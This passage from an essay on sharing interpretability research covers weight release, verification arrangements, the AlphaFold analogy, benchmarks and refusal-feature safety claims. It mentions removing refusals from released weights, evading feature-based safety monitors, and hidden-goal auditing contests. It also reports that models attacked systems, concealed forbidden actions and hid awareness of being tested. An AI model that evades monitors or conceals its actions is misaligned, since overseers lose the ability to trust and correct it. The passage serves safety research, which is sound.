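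Misuse is the better reason for withholding the weights of a very capable model. People who have the weights can train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, and the company can't recall the copies. Interpretability might make this easier, for example by identifying the features behind refusals. Barez and colleagues include malicious exploitation among the risks of interpretability research. A list of refusal features is much less useful to attackers who can't change the model, but they might still learn how to avoid activating features that a company's safety monitors track.

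These reasons justify keeping many weights private, and perhaps some dictionaries, but they are much less convincing for withholding the prompts that researchers tried or the tests that failed.

### What could outsiders verify?

Companies could open up their research in at least four ways without releasing the weights of their latest models.

| Arrangement | What an outsider could verify | What they would have to trust |
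|---|---|---|
| Delayed release of weights and dictionaries | Any published result, by rerunning it and trying new tests | Everything, until the release |
| Supervised access on a company's servers | Published results, and new tests that the company's terms allow | That the servers run the right model |
| Deposit of methods and evidence without weights | Whether the conclusions follow from the data, and whether the code works on other models | That the data are genuine and complete |
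| Replication on open models | Whether the method works and similar mechanisms occur elsewhere | Any claim specific to the closed model |

Releasing models after a delay would eventually allow the most thorough checks. A model loses commercial value as better ones replace it, and releasing it adds little risk once open-weight models can do the same things. Claude 3.5 Haiku is now well behind the best open-weight models, so Anthropic could probably release it, along with its transcoders, unless the weights would reveal methods the company still uses.

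A promise to release a model later needs a safeguard, as Celera's plan for quarterly releases showed. When a company publishes its findings, it could give an independent organisation a copy of the weights to hold in escrow. It could also publish a hash of the file, so that outsiders can later check that they received the same model.

For current models, supervised access is the best option. The National Deep Inference Fabric already lets researchers examine and alter open-weight models remotely, and a company could offer similar access to its own models. The value of that access would depend largely on the limits the company set. Celera's weekly allowance was enough to study a gene but not to compare whole genomes. Similarly, a small computing allowance could let researchers test one latent but not a whole dictionary. GISAID can cut off its critics, and a company shouldn't have that power.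 An independent body could choose the researchers, who would be free to publish unfavourable results after a short security check.

Companies could start depositing evidence without weights almost immediately. An archive should ask for the activations as well, since outsiders can't recompute them for a closed model. With the recorded activations and the dictionary, an outsider could run the encoder and decoder to check which latents were active and how large the reconstruction error was. In a model as wide as Gemma 2 9B, the activations for 100 tokens at one layer take up only about 0.7 megabytes. Depositing activations would reveal the model's width, which some companies keep secret. It also wouldn't let outsiders test causal claims, because an intervention requires running the rest of the model.

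A company could also run prompts that outsiders chose and publish every result, which would make selective reporting harder. Two companies could analyse each other's recorded activations, much as the genome centres planned to reassemble each other's raw data.

Researchers are already attempting replications on open models, but Lindsey and colleagues report that behaviours in small models are often less "exciting" than those in Haiku. Failing to find planning in Gemma 2 2B would not show that Anthropic was wrong about Haiku, since the smaller model might not plan.

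Open models also let researchers follow up on puzzling results. When a model completes a rhyme with "bent", some of the features it uses promote words ending in "-nt", "-en" or "-es". Lindsey and colleagues can't yet tell whether the model combines these rough rules or the transcoder has split one rhyme feature into several. With an open model, anyone can train a different transcoder and check. Only Anthropic could investigate the same question about Haiku, so Neuronpedia should mark the Haiku graphs as results that no outside team has been able to rerun.

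## Does shared infrastructure make alignment research grow faster and become more trustworthy?

Alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend, grows faster if researchers get more findings from the same effort, and becomes more trustworthy if more of those findings hold up. It can grow faster without becoming more trustworthy. For example, the attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku gave other researchers plenty of ideas, although nobody outside Anthropic can rerun them. A website with millions of unchecked labels could easily speed up research while making it less trustworthy.

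### From the Protein Data Bank to AlphaFold

Biology's best example of shared infrastructure helping research grow faster is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's structure from its amino acid sequence. Berman and Burley (2025), in *Protein Data Bank (PDB)*, call structure prediction the archive's most widely appreciated benefit. Both have helped run the archive, but the history mostly supports their claim.

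The first AlphaFold learned from 29,427 structures in the Protein Data Bank, according to *A Review of Deep Learning Methods for Antibodies*. In 2018 it entered CASP, a contest held every two years. Entrants receive the sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories have worked out but not released, and assessors compare the predictions with the experimental results. AlphaFold came first, producing accurate structures for 24 of the 43 protein sections that had no known related structure to use as a template.

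Its successor, AlphaFold2, did far better in 2020. *Assessment of prediction methods for protein structures determined by NMR in CASP14* gives its average score on 96 targets as 0.88, where the score is:

GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

P₁ is the share of amino acids that the prediction places within 1 ångström of their true position, and the others use limits of 2, 4 and 8 ångströms. A prediction with shares of 70, 88, 96 and 98 per cent scores 0.88. AlphaFold2's typical error was about 1.5 ångströms, roughly the length of a carbon-carbon bond.

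The contest made this result hard to dismiss. *AlphaFold Models of Small Proteins Rival the Accuracy of Solution NMR Structures* points out that AlphaFold2's training structures ran only to April 2018 and that many of the 2020 targets had no relative among them. Measurements of proteins in solution also made it possible for the study to compare AlphaFold2's models with crystal structures. For about half of the proteins that had a crystal structure, AlphaFold2's model fitted the measurements slightly better than the crystal structure did.

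AlphaFold2 also needed things that the Protein Data Bank could not supply, including a huge number of protein sequences and new machine-learning methods, especially attention. The sequences came from other public databases, such as MGnify and UniRef90. Comparing thousands of related sequences gives clues about which parts of a protein are close together, because when two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often comes with a matching mutation in the other.

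The developers also added the system's own predictions to the experimental training data. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* describes how they trained the system on known structures, used it to predict structures for about 350,000 more sequences, and kept the high-confidence predictions. They then retrained it from scratch on both kinds of data. *AlphaFold2 in biomedical research* reports that these predictions made up 75 per cent of the final training mix. Training on experimental structures alone had already given high accuracy, so the predictions supplemented the archive rather than replacing it.

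Funders also helped fill the archive. In 2000 the US government launched the Protein Structure Initiative to determine the structure of every distinct protein shape, including shapes few laboratories would have chosen to study. Without the archive, AlphaFold would have had very little to learn from. But the archive was almost 50 years old by 2020, and for most of that time it had not been enough to produce a system like AlphaFold.

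Neuronpedia's 50 million entries could not play the same role today. A protein structure adds information from an experiment, while most Neuronpedia labels are a language model's guesses, so a system trained on them would mainly learn to imitate those guesses. Intervention results would be better training data because they record what the studied model did.

### Does interpretability have anything like CASP?

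CASP works because laboratories know the right answers and the entrants don't. Interpretability researchers rarely have a right answer to check their results against. They do have common benchmarks, including SAEBench for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) for methods that locate circuits and concepts. But Barez and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that the field still lacked widely accepted standards for evaluation. Researchers judge SAEs by reconstruction or feature quality, and circuit methods by coverage or faithfulness, so it is hard to tell which of two methods reveals more about a model.

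Even so, a shared test can keep other researchers from pursuing a misleading result. Several teams compared transcoders on GPT-2 using the same 260 prompts. One design added a direct connection from the transcoder's input to its output. It had lower reconstruction error than the plain version, but Lindsey and colleagues report that its attribution graphs were generally no better and often worse. A team that measured only reconstruction error would have recommended the wrong design.

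The closest thing to CASP is a contest in which researchers train a model to have a hidden goal, then ask teams who don't know the goal to find it. Barez and colleagues describe one such contest, which let its organisers compare the teams' techniques. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) uses a similar benchmark with AI agents as the investigators. One part of a natural language autoencoder turns a model's activations into a written description, and the other tries to recover the activations from that description. Agents that could read these descriptions did better than agents that couldn't.

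Barez and colleagues cite a less encouraging study, in which activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about another model's activations) gave AI investigators no clear advantage over simply questioning the model. Planted goals may also be easier to find than goals that develop by accident. A regular contest with new models each time would still give the field better evidence than it has now, and the organisers could deposit the old models for others to practise on.

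### Has sharing sped anything up?

Researchers reuse one another's work. A recent example is the Jacobian lens, one of Anthropic's tools for reading which concepts a model represents partway through its computation. It estimates how small changes at one layer affect what comes later, averaged over many positions in a text. Other researchers published an improvement on LessWrong. In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, combined that improvement with their own, which mostly removes positions that add noise. They released their code and lenses, and Neuronpedia hosts a demonstration. The new lens is still a single table of numbers for each layer, so people can use it directly in software written for the old one.

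Shared transcoders have led to findings about models as well as better tools. A fragment such as "Because the suspect changed the file" could continue with "he was arrested" or with "was discarded". Researchers found features in a small Llama model that track where clauses end and help determine which reading it follows. Changing those features changed how the model continued the sentence.

These examples show reuse, but they can't show how quickly the same researchers would have worked without it. Biology has better evidence. Celera's restrictions reduced later work on the affected genes by an estimated 20 to 30 per cent. Access to a dictionary may matter less than access to a gene, because a well-funded team can train its own dictionary. Access probably matters most to students and small groups, who can't afford to train one.

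### Crowding around GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B

Researchers may keep studying the same topics even when data on others are openly available. Stoeger and colleagues found in 2018 that biologists still concentrated on human genes that were already well studied. The complete human genome had been public for about 15 years by then, so a shortage of data can't be the main reason. Earlier results and laboratory tools make a well-studied gene easier to study again. A database can add to this advantage because its pages on the best-studied genes are the most useful.

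GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B seem to attract interpretability researchers for similar reasons. GPT-2 was the test case for studies of unstable latents, dictionary size and the effect of an analyst's choices on circuits. Gemma 2 2B had public transcoders, so it was one of the first two models that circuit-tracer supported. A count of papers by model would show how concentrated the research is. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) argues that most circuit studies cover a single model, often at a single point in its training. A reader who learns about a circuit in GPT-2 Small usually can't tell whether GPT-2 Medium has it too.

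It is useful, to some extent, for many researchers to study the same model. Critics found problems with the best-known GPT-2 circuit partly because so many people could rerun it, and a result that nobody else checks may stay wrong for years. But safety researchers care about much larger models. Trott found that in larger Pythia models, attention heads that focus on the previous token appear earlier, develop faster and reach a higher peak, a trend that could not have been found by studying one model. To help the research grow, adding a few more sizes of a familiar model may therefore be more useful than adding another million latents from the same one.

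### From a "refusal" feature to a safety claim

One finding about Claude 3.5 Haiku shows that it takes much more than a label to reach a conclusion about safety. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, investigated why the model gives wrong answers to people who say they intend to do harm. They wrote 129 questions with two possible answers each, and the model got them all right. When a statement of harmful intent came first, accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent (62 questions), about what guessing would produce. A model that always picked the wrong answer on purpose would have scored close to zero.

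The researchers traced the errors to attention heads. A head compares a "query" from the current position with a "key" from each earlier position, and takes most of its information from the positions where they match best. Harm-detection features affected the keys, refusal features affected the query, and together they reduced the model's attention to the correct answer. When the researchers pushed one refusal feature in the opposite direction, accuracy rose to 93 per cent, or 120 questions.

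Goel and colleagues present this as an early result, like one shared at a lab meeting. If a company went much further and claimed it could catch Claude withholding information by monitoring the refusal feature, its argument would need five steps.

| Step | What a database could add | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| The feature represents refusal | Tests on new text; matches in dictionaries with other seeds | Little, once someone has run the tests |
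| It causes the wrong answers | The intervention code; comparisons with other features | A repeat by outsiders, who lack the weights |
| It works by reducing attention to the right answer | Rival explanations and what each predicts | Experiments that can tell them apart |
| The same thing happens in ordinary conversations | Results from other prompts, including failures | Realistic tests, since two-option questions are a narrow sample |
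| The monitor catches every case of withholding | A record of how much of the model researchers examined | Evidence that the model has no other way to withhold |

A database helps most with the first two steps and least with the last step, which matters most for safety. Suppose the label has a 90 per cent chance of being right and, if it is, the monitor has a 50 per cent chance of working in real use. The whole claim then has a 45 per cent chance of being true. Making the label certain would raise that only to 50 per cent.

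Claims that something is absent are especially hard to support. Barez and colleagues give the example of a team that examines 1,000 features chosen for their malicious-sounding labels, finds none that contribute to deception, and concludes that the model is safer. A feature with a harmless label could still contribute. The team may also have searched only a substitute model made of transcoders, and the original could contain a mechanism that the substitute lacks. Barez and colleagues recommend narrower claims, such as finding no deception circuit among the parts with the top 10 per cent of attribution scores. A database could require every claim of absence to state what the researchers searched.

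Shared infrastructure could also help readers find later corrections. In 2023 researchers explained how small neural networks learn to combine the elements of a mathematical group, such as a set of rotations. In 2024 a second team argued that the explanation was incomplete and offered another. In 2025 a third team found both incomplete and proposed a broader account that covered them. Researchers made these corrections without a central database, probably because anyone can train networks that small. But someone who finds only the 2023 paper won't know about the other two, and a shared record could link all three.

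### Could a catalogue make research worse?

A catalogue can give weak labels more authority than they deserve. A researcher's guess looks like an established fact once it moves from a notebook to a page with an identifier, a graph and a score. Barez and colleagues warn that automated analysis can seem rigorous enough for people to stop questioning it. They also describe a possible loop in which developers use automated explanations to improve a model, then use that model to write more explanations, which reinforces the original errors.

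Research on neurons shows that old scores can be misleading. In 2023 an OpenAI project found that only about 1.7 per cent of a language model's neurons were interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Nick Cammarata, who started that project and now works at Goodfire, has since changed his mind. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he estimates that in Qwen3-32B, a much newer model, about 90 per cent of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) have one main job, and another 7 per cent or so have two related jobs.

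Part of the change comes from better tools. One neuron responds to the Titanic but also seemed to respond to several unrelated things. In many of those cases it was detecting that the next word would be "boat", which the labelling tool missed because it used only earlier words. A database that recorded "uninterpretable" as a property of the neuron, rather than as the result of one tool, could have discouraged people from studying it again.

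Cammarata also argues that researchers misread the main evidence for superposition, and that they can study neurons directly without first training a dictionary. The Information calls his research controversial, and he calls it a working hypothesis. The percentages are preliminary and depend on what counts as one job. But if he is even partly right, researchers have put a lot of work into cataloguing SAE latents that they may not need.

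Neuronpedia's return to neurons in November 2026 is fairly reassuring because it shows that hosting one method has not stopped the site from hosting another. Benchmarks are more likely than hosting to prolong work on an old method. If a student can publish a paper by beating the best score on an SAE benchmark, people will keep improving SAEs whether or not anyone still needs them.

### What if the effort belongs elsewhere?

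The teams that supplied many of the field's methods and dictionaries no longer make complete explanations their main goal. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced its move from ambitious reverse engineering to problems that directly affect whether advanced AI goes well (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*).

Anthropic's team followed a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts, but now concentrates more on work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Newer models can also do more reasoning without writing it down, so reading their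 written reasoning may catch fewer problems. Lindsey adds that fully explaining a model has proved difficult, while translating its activity into text has gone better. Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on such tools, though it does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

This counts against a plan to label every latent in every model. Natural language autoencoders helped Anthropic audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and the auditors did not need a finished catalogue to use them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the autoencoders revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so, and that other methods supported the finding.

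It is a weaker argument against sharing. An investigator who reads a worrying description of a model's activity needs to know how often such descriptions are wrong, and pooling results from many audits would be the best way to find out. Storage is also cheap. Berman and Burley estimate that preserving data in the Protein Data Bank costs about 1 per cent as much as determining the structures. If an interpretability archive cost a similar share, it would divert little money from other safety work, but having people review all 50 million labels would divert far more, at something like $208 million.

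All of these plans rely on the assumption that understanding a model makes it safer, which Barez and colleagues call "largely untested". They want investors to estimate how much safety a large interpretability project would add compared with other uses of the money. Hidden-goal contests could help estimate this for a catalogue. Organisers could give a random half of the teams access to the labels and past results, while giving all teams the same time and computing. They would then count the hidden goals each half found and the false alarms each raised. If the catalogue made no difference, funders would have a good reason to pay for monitors and behavioural tests instead.
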